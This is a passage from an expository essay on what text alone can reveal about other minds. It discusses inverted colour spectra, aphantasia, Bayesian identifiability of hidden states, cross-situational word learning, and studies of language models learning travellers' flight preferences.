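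Palmer found three rearrangements that avoid these problems. One swaps red and green, another swaps blue with yellow and black with white, and the third does both. Whether anyone would notice them depends on colour categories. English has basic words for orange, pink and purple, which are reddish, but none for their greenish counterparts. If orange stands out in experience as a colour of its own, and yellow-green does not, a man whose red and green were swapped would find that limes stood out and oranges did not, and he might say so. But if orange is a basic colour only because English speakers treat it as one, he would have learned the same categories as everyone else.

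Kawakita and colleagues' results also suggest, although they do not discuss this, that the average person's colour space is lopsided enough to tell most of the 93 colours apart by their relations alone. If the space had an exact symmetry, matching each colour to its mirror image would fit as well as the correct matching. Their program could still have found the correct matching by luck, but about half of the best-fitting matchings should have been mirror images. Instead, they report that the best-fitting matchings tended to be correct.

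Some men may actually see red and green swapped. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin pointed out in 1996 that a man could inherit the two common kinds of red-green colour-blindness together. Each puts the wrong pigment in one type of cone, a cell in the eye that responds to colour. With both pigments exchanged, he could tell red from green as well as anybody. If his brain treats signals from the two types of cone in the usual way, tomatoes may look green to him, though he would have learned to call them red.

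Even if colour space has no exact symmetry, that asymmetry rules out only rearrangements of the same colours. Ben might still have experiences unlike any of Ann's but related to each other in exactly the same way as hers. Palmer concludes more generally that behaviour can reveal the structure of someone's colour experience but not which experiences have that structure.

Philosophers disagree about whether anything is then left to know. A *functionalist* thinks an experience is defined by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states, so if Ben's experience of tomatoes plays exactly the same part in his mind as Ann's does in hers, it is the same experience. Someone who believes in private qualities replies that the experiences could still differ in what they are like. On that view, there is a fact about how tomatoes look to Ben that no amount of text could settle.

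A functionalist can't assume that text is enough, though, because the role an experience plays includes brain processes that may never affect anyone's words. Text also can't show whether the functionalist or the believer in private qualities is right, because both expect Ann and Ben to say the same things.

A change within one person is easier to detect. If Ben's red and green were swapped overnight, he would wake up and say that the grass had turned red, because he would remember how it used to look. Nobody can compare Ann's experiences with Ben's in this way, because nobody has both.

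### People who thought "picture it" was a metaphor

Some differences in experience do affect what people say, yet go unnoticed for a long time. In 1880 the English scientist Francis Galton published a survey in which he asked people to think of their breakfast table that morning and describe the picture that came to mind. He reported that most of the scientists he first asked "protested that mental imagery was unknown to them". They had taken other people's talk of seeing things in the mind's eye for a figure of speech. One replied that he no more saw a remembered scene than a man sees the thousand lines of Sophocles that he can recite. (Galton exaggerated how common this was among scientists. William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins concluded in 2006 that his own published figures do not support the claim.)

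The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named the inability to visualise *aphantasia* in 2015. The people they studied had typically found out they had it in their teens or twenties, when they realised from conversation or reading that others meant it literally when they talked about seeing things in their "mind's eye".

Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, puts the share of people with aphantasia at 1 to 4 per cent, and notes that estimates depend heavily on the method. Researchers usually use a questionnaire that asks people to imagine 16 things, such as a rising sun, and rate each image from 1 (no image) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). Total scores therefore run from 16 to 80. Some researchers count only people who score 16 as having aphantasia. Others have set the upper limit at 23, 25 or 32, so a person who scores 24 is counted in some studies but not in others.

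A low score might not mean that someone's experience is unusual. Phillips discusses whether people with aphantasia might have ordinary imagery but describe it differently, or might be mistaken about their own experience. There is some reason to doubt that their experience is unusual, because they do about as well as other people on tasks that seem to need imagery. In one such task, people decide whether two drawings show the same solid shape from different angles, which most people say they do by turning the shape in their mind.

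Other evidence suggests that people differ in their mental imagery, not only in how they describe it. *The Visualizer's Fallacy* (Scholz, 2024) reviews experiments in which most people's pupils shrink when they imagine something bright, while the pupils of people with aphantasia do not. People with aphantasia also sweat less when they hear frightening stories in the dark. In another experiment, each eye sees a different image, such as one red and one green. Most people are more likely to see red first if they have just imagined it, but people with aphantasia are not.

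If people with aphantasia really lack imagery, they must solve the tasks in some other way. Scholz thinks they do, and that people who visualise are wrong to assume everyone has to. Phillips argues that the questionnaire covers only how things look, including their colour and detail, and that someone can lack images of that kind but still have a sense of where things are and how they would fit together if they moved. On his account, most people with aphantasia use this spatial imagery to turn the shape. A person can therefore answer every question sincerely and still give readers the false impression that they have no imagery of any kind.

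### Would an ideal reader have noticed?

People on both sides assumed that other minds work like their own, a mistake often called the *typical mind fallacy*. Galton's scientists thought nobody saw pictures in the mind. Scholz describes how psychologists and philosophers didn't believe Bill Faw, a psychology professor with aphantasia, when he told them that he saw nothing. The assumption is reasonable for anyone who has only one mind to go by, and Quine recommended something like it to his linguist. But if 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, the assumption will be right about 96 per cent of other people for someone who visualises and wrong about the same 96 per cent for someone with aphantasia.

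An ideal Bayesian learner does not have to assume that other people's minds work like its own. Suppose a listener without mental imagery starts with a probability of only 1 in 1,000 that people who talk of mental pictures mean it literally. Hearing "I can picture it" does not help, because people would say this either way. But a complaint that the hero of a film looks nothing like the man the reader had pictured is a little more likely if readers really see something. If each such remark is 1.5 times as likely when people mean it literally, and the remarks are independent, 17 of them make the odds about even and 34 make them nearly 1,000 to 1 in favour of the literal meaning. Most people hear more than 34 such remarks while growing up, but a listener who dismisses each one as a metaphor and then forgets it does not accumulate the evidence.

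There is also some evidence that people knew about the variation before Galton. Phillips quotes the philosopher Alexander Bain, who wrote in 1880 that "the existence of such variations has been known at all times". If Bain was right, a reader of everything would have had reports of it to learn from. Many people failed to notice the difference, but it may still have been present in what others said and wrote, because listeners who model others on themselves can miss it.

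Writers who lack imagery are harder to identify if they never mention it, but the rest of their writing may contain clues that the earlier calculation left out. Phillips cites studies in which people with aphantasia described past and imagined events in less detail than other people did, and one in which they gave 30 per cent less information as eyewitnesses.

Suppose that people with imagery include an average of ten visual details in an account, people without it include an average of seven, and both counts follow a Poisson distribution. Someone without imagery is then about 1.65 times as likely as someone with it to write an account with exactly seven details. If 4 per cent of people lack imagery, 16 such accounts by the same writer would raise the probability that the writer lacks it to more than 99 per cent.

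However, the reader would need to know the two averages, and researchers can measure them only after asking people about their imagery. Without them, the reader might find a group of writers who include few visual details but could not tell whether those writers lack images or just don't describe them. Phillips raises the same doubt about the experiments. In one, people drew photographs from memory, and those with aphantasia drew fewer objects but were also much less likely to add objects that weren't in the photographs. They may have remembered as much as the others but been more cautious about what they drew.

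Once people know the difference exists, they can ask about it. Some overcorrect. Students in a survey Phillips cites guessed that about a third of the population has aphantasia. But asking works only if different experiences lead to different answers. Galton's questionnaire also asked about the colours of the breakfast table, and a man who saw red and green exactly swapped would have given the same answers as someone who did not.

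## Evidence that can decide between equivalent hypotheses

Suppose researchers can tell who has vivid imagery without relying on what people write, for example by checking whether their pupils shrink when they imagine something bright. They find 600 people with imagery, 40 per cent of whom have mentioned it in writing. Text alone showed only that the share of people with imagery, multiplied by the rate at which they mention it, was 0.12. Dividing 0.12 by 0.4 gives a share of 0.3. Allowing for sampling error, the share is between 0.27 and 0.33, whereas even unlimited text left anything from 0.12 to 1 possible.

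A learner could reach the same answer without a survey by assuming that people with imagery mention it 40 per cent of the time. But the survey could have produced a different figure. If the true rate were 20 per cent, 600 survey answers would almost certainly reveal it, and no amount of text could. A learner can use Bayes' rule to update on new evidence, but not to find new assumptions or choose between them.

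New evidence usually relies on assumptions of its own. The survey's result depends on how accurately the pupil test identifies people with imagery. If a fifth of the people the test selects have no imagery, and so never mention it, then 50 per cent of those who do have it mention it, and the share of people with imagery is 0.24.

### Three views of the same guest

The host who records what guests say about the soup and whether they refuse a second bowl has a similar problem. In the original model, pleased guests call the soup fine with probability 0.4 and refuse a second bowl with probability 0.3, while for polite guests the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. The model that swaps the two groups fits the records equally well, and so do many others. In one of them, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.35 for pleased guests and 0.9 and 0.55 for polite ones. This model and the original both predict that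 60 per cent of guests will call the soup fine, 45 per cent will refuse a second bowl and 30 per cent will do both.

Now suppose the host also records who leaves soup in the bowl, which pleased guests do with probability 0.1 and polite ones with probability 0.5. Let d be the gap between the two groups for each behaviour, so d is 0.4 for the remark, 0.3 for refusing and 0.4 for leaving soup. If half of the guests are pleased, and the behaviours are independent within each group, two behaviours occur together more often than they would by chance. The excess is

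d₁ × d₂ / 4

The host can measure all three covariances, which are 0.03 for the remark and refusing, 0.04 for the remark and leaving soup, and 0.03 for refusing and leaving soup. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives d₁²/4 = 0.04, so d₁, the gap for the remark, is either 0.4 or −0.4. This rules out the rival model, which has a gap of 0.6. If the host doesn't know that half of the guests are pleased, he or she needs one more equation, which the share of guests who do all three things provides.

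The host cannot tell from the records whether the gap is 0.4 or −0.4, because reversing the sign of all three gaps leaves every product unchanged. Reversing them is the same as swapping the labels "pleased" and "polite", so the host needs a little outside information to tell which label is which. Suppose the host reads in one guest's diary that she loved the soup. If she also praised it more warmly than "fine", took a second bowl and finished it, her case favours the correct labels by more than 9 to 1.

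The mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved a general theorem of this kind in the 1970s, and Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, applied it to a wide range of statistical models. Suppose there are r hidden states and three observations, or *views*, that are independent of each other once we know the state. For each view, list the probabilities that each state gives to its possible outcomes. The view's *Kruskal rank* I is the largest number such that, in any I of these lists, none is a weighted sum of the others. The three views identify everything up to relabelling if

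I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

In the soup example, the three ranks are each 2, so they sum to 6, just enough for two states. Two views are not enough in general. Allman and colleagues show that 2 log₂ r + 1 yes-or-no views, with the logarithm rounded up, are normally enough for r states, or 21 views for a thousand states.

"Normally" allows for exceptions that together have zero volume, like the exceptions to Doob's theorem. One exception occurs when two states give every view the same probabilities. The data then reveal only the combined share of people in the two states. A man who sees red and green swapped, but says and does everything that other people do, is an exception of this type. Philosophers who ask about the inverted spectrum are asking about these cases, even though mathematicians can reasonably neglect them as infinitely rare.

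In a *hidden Markov model*, a hidden state changes from word to word, and each word depends only on the current state. Given that state, the earlier words, the current word and the later words are independent, so the text itself can provide three views of the state. Allman and colleagues derive a formula which implies that, for a language with 10,000 words and a million hidden states, the frequencies of five-word sequences are normally enough to identify the whole model, up to relabelling the states. Passive text can therefore reveal a great deal of hidden structure, provided the language fits this model and the learner knows how many states there are.

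The independence assumption is often doubtful. Guests who had a large lunch will refuse more and leave some in the bowl whether or not they like the soup. The host's calculation would then give the wrong gaps, and the records usually wouldn't reveal the mistake, because three yes-or-no behaviours provide only seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

Many hidden states, such as mood and tiredness, vary by degree, and a person's words may depend on several of them in complicated ways. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* is meant to separate such quantities using measurements that mix them. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, explain that the separation is impossible if the measurements are independent samples from a single distribution and the mixing can take any smooth, invertible form. If the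 hidden causes only had to be independent of each other, any one of the measurements could count as a hidden cause.

An *auxiliary variable*, such as the time of each measurement, can solve the problem. The hidden quantities must be independent at any given time, and their distributions must change with time in sufficiently varied ways. For n quantities, the proof requires at least 2n + 1 suitably different times, so two quantities, such as mood and tiredness, require five. The learner trains a classifier to distinguish measurements paired with their true times from measurements paired with shuffled times. With unlimited data, the classifier recovers each quantity separately, up to an invertible change of scale, so a high number might mean either a good mood or a bad one. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) extends the approach to several views of the same hidden quantities.

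### Does predicting the next word identify concepts?

Some recent papers ask whether a system that learns only to predict text also identifies the concepts behind it. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of discrete concepts c, such as topic and sentiment, generates both the text so far, x, and the next token. They argue that an ideal predictor's internal representation of the text, f(x), is then approximately

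f(x) ≈ A × [log P(c | x)] + b

The brackets contain the log posterior probability of every combination of concepts, and A and b are a fixed matrix and vector. If this is right, a good predictor's representation is a mixture of the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian learner would calculate.

The result requires the text and the next token to determine the concepts almost completely. Liu and colleagues point out that a speaker's intent can influence a sentence without being visible in it, and the approximation may fail in such cases. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) also assumes that the conditional entropy of the concepts given the text is close to zero. Cheng and Cotterell's ambiguous utterances do not meet this condition. These theorems therefore describe how a system represents concepts that the text already determines, and they don't expand what text can determine.

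Someone who looks inside the system also has to undo the matrix A, which usually requires labelled examples like the ones Andreas used. Even that may not recover everything, because thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations but f(x) typically contains a few thousand numbers, so many different sets of probabilities can produce the same representation.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gets a stronger result, in which the learner identifies each hidden concept separately, but it needs stronger assumptions about structure. One is that each concept has a "pure" observed variable, linked only to that concept. For a feeling such as pain, this might be a word that people use only when they feel it, but actors and people who exaggerate their symptoms use words for pain too.

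In many language models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, such a pattern appears either in every model that makes the same predictions or in none of them. The pattern is therefore more than an accident of training, but this doesn't show that anything in speakers' minds has the same structure. Even perfect prediction may not determine other parts of a representation. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* notes that a perfect predictor's internal state can still drift in ways that don't affect its predictions.

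### Words and the things in view

A child who hears a new word can usually see some of the things the speaker might be talking about. Bender and Koller's octopus lacks this evidence, although a single scene rarely settles what the word means.

In *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics* (2007), Yu and Smith tested whether people can combine information from several ambiguous scenes. On each trial, adults heard several unfamiliar words and saw pictures of several objects, with no indication of which word went with which picture. A year later, Yu and Smith published a similar study of 12- and 14-month-olds, *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*. According to a review by Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues, *What have we learned from 15 years of research on cross-situational word learning?* (2023), the two studies showed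 that learners can match words with objects despite uncertainty on each occasion.

This works because a wrong object is unlikely to keep appearing with the word. Suppose there are 20 words for 20 objects, and each trial presents four random words with their four objects. After hearing a word once, the learner has four candidates. Each wrong candidate has a 3 in 19 chance of appearing the next time the word occurs. A learner with perfect memory has a 58 per cent chance of having one candidate left after two hearings, and a 93 per cent chance after three.

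People do not always learn words by Bayesian updating. *Cross-Situational Learning* reports that participants rigorously eliminated candidate meanings when there was little uncertainty, but relied on rough estimates of how often each meaning occurred with the word when there was more. Other experiments suggest that people keep just one guess about a word's meaning until something contradicts it.

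According to *Reinforcement and inference in cross-situational word learning*, a word and its object always appear together in the typical experiment. But parents also talk about things that are out of sight. A learner that eliminated every absent object would soon rule out the right one, but a Bayesian learner can allow for absences. Suppose a dog is in view 70 per cent of the time when someone says "dog", and 3 times in 19 when someone says an unrelated word. If a child hears "dog" ten times and sees a dog seven of those times, the odds that the word refers to dogs rise by a factor of about 1,500. To calculate this, the child must know roughly how often people talk about what is in front of them.

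*The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* points out that children don't face Quine's problem of interpreting a word from a single scene. Repeated scenes help a child decide whether "rabbit" means the animal or the grass it is sitting on, but they don't help rule out Quine's "undetached rabbit part".

*Using Speakers' Referential Intentions to Model Early Cross-Situational Word Learning* (Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes word learning as a "chicken and egg" problem. A child who knew what speakers were talking about could easily learn their words, and vice versa. The paper's Bayesian model infers what speakers are talking about and what their words mean at the same time.

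Suppose a child knows the word "ball" but not "whisk", and hears "whisk" when a ball and a whisk are on the table. If the speaker meant the ball, she would have said "ball" nine times out of ten. If she meant the whisk, she would have had to use a word the child does not know. The unfamiliar word therefore favours the whisk by 10 to 1, which gives the child evidence about both what the speaker meant and what the word means. A glance towards the whisk would be direct evidence of what she meant.

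Frank and colleagues tested their model on annotated recordings of mothers and infants. The word meanings it inferred were more often correct than those of the models they compared it with. *A Bayesian Framework for Cross-Situational Word-Learning*, an earlier version of the work, also describes an extension that learns which social cues indicate what a speaker is referring to. The collection of recordings was small, and researchers still disagree about how well these results apply to everyday life. *Seeking Meaning* raises the same question about cross-situational learning in general, although experiments have shown that people can learn verbs and adjectives this way as well as nouns.

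### What one question can settle

A listener who does not understand a remark can ask what the speaker meant. When Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, a listener may think she is equally likely to mean the animal or a cricket bat, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the listener asks "Do you mean the animal?", a truthful answer removes that uncertainty and so provides 1 bit of information.

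The *expected information gain* of a question is the mutual information between its answer and what the speaker meant:

H(answer) − H(answer | meaning)

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses this measure for experiments in general, including yes-or-no questions. If Sita answers wrongly one time in ten, whichever meaning she intended, the gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53. Asking "Is something stuck in the window?" gains nothing, because she would say yes with either meaning.

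An indirect question can be more informative than a direct one. Suppose the host asks Ann whether she likes the soup, and that pleased guests always say yes while polite ones say yes 95 per cent of the time. Her answer then provides less than 0.03 bits of information, compared with 0.12 for her unprompted remark. The host could instead ask whether she would prefer soup or salad next time. If pleased guests choose soup 80 per cent of the time and polite ones 20 per cent, her answer provides 0.28 bits. But the host would need to know these percentages.

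People can also correct misunderstandings, which linguists call *repair*. Suppose the listener tells Sita, "I'll put it back with the cricket things." If she meant the animal, she would object four times out of five, and if she meant the cricket bat, she would not object. If she doesn't object, the probability that she meant the cricket bat rises from 1/2 to 5/6. Someone reading a transcript can use the same evidence, but cannot reply to Sita to prompt a correction.

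Asking people questions can distinguish between some hypotheses that fit everything they write unprompted. Someone with vivid imagery who has never thought to mention it may describe it when asked. But asking doesn't help if the rival hypotheses predict the same answer, as they do for the man with swapped colours and for the smoker who says he wants to quit.

### Assuming that other minds are similar

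People fill many of the remaining gaps by assuming that others think as they do. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, illustrate this with a well-known test for children. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out playing. Most people over the age of four or five expect him to look in the blue cupboard when he comes back. But Maxi may know that his mother prefers to keep food in the green one, or he may have unusual beliefs about how objects behave. No finite number of observations could exclude every such possibility.

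Apperly and colleagues argue that people agree about Maxi because they share background assumptions, which they learn from each other much as they learn what counts as funny or rude. On this view, being good at reading minds partly means attributing thoughts that other people, including the person in question, would find plausible. This convincingly explains how people manage with so little evidence, but people who share an assumption can also share a mistake, as Galton's scientists did about mental imagery.

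The assumption rests partly on evidence, because everyone can observe their own mind directly. Suppose a woman with vivid imagery starts out treating every possible share of people with imagery as equally likely. Counting herself as one random case raises the probability that the next person has it from 1/2 to 2/3. To be almost certain that the next person has it, she must also assume that human minds are much alike, which is how the typical mind fallacy arises. A learner that has only text has no human mind of its own to count.

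The same assumption could help children learn words much faster. Suppose a parent says a new word with ten objects in view, and 80 per cent of the time means the one that most interests the child. A child who expects this starts with 1.4 bits of uncertainty about what the parent means, compared with 3.3 bits for a learner who considers all ten equally likely. The assumption also leads the child, like Quine's linguist, to prefer "rabbit" to "undetached rabbit part", although no scene could show that "rabbit" was right.

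### Learning what a traveller wants

A learner may have enough evidence and still not use it well. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models learn a user's preferences from the user's choices. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated traveller and was then told which one the traveller preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

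They compared the models with a Bayesian Assistant, a program that started with equal probabilities for 624 possible sets of preferences and updated them exactly. They also trained three smaller models in two ways: on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted, and on conversations with the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. The table shows the results for one of these models, Gemma 2 9B, with the others for comparison.

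| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma, untrained for the task | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 57% | 76% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight untrained models, reached 58 per cent after five rounds. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, explain that untrained models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest flight. Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses worked better than training on correct answers, even though its early guesses were often wrong. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, because the guesses show a model how to remain uncertain while it has little evidence. The benefit also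 carried over to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy at recommending hotels rose from 37 to 66 per cent without any training on hotels.

Even the Bayesian Assistant cannot always recover what a traveller wants. Each preference has one of five strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive. Two travellers who care only about price, one weakly and one strongly, make exactly the same choices. There are 80 such pairs among the 624 travellers, and no number of rounds would distinguish the two travellers in a pair. This does not affect the assistant's recommendations, which depend only on what the traveller will choose.

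After several rounds, all the assistants did worse with 500 real people than with simulated travellers, because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. The untrained models did well from the start but did not improve, probably because most people want similar things, such as low prices. The Bayesian-trained models did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself, whose speaker model assumes that travellers never choose against their preferences, an assumption that exact updating could not correct.

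Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, fitted readouts of the trained models' internal activity, using the Bayesian Assistant's own probabilities as labels. The readout of the Bayesian-trained model matched the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the traveller more closely than the readout of the other trained model did. Transferring the Bayesian-trained model's internal beliefs to the other model improved its recommendations, but not to the Bayesian-trained model's level.

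The models that Qiu and colleagues tested are now several generations old. Filbry and colleagues found that newer models still generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning step by step, but can calculate posteriors exactly in a simulated laboratory when they do reason. If they can also run code, they can closely approximate posteriors that have no exact formula. The researchers had set the laboratory's prior and the probability of every experimental result themselves, whereas a model that advises real travellers has to estimate how the travellers' wants lead to their choices.
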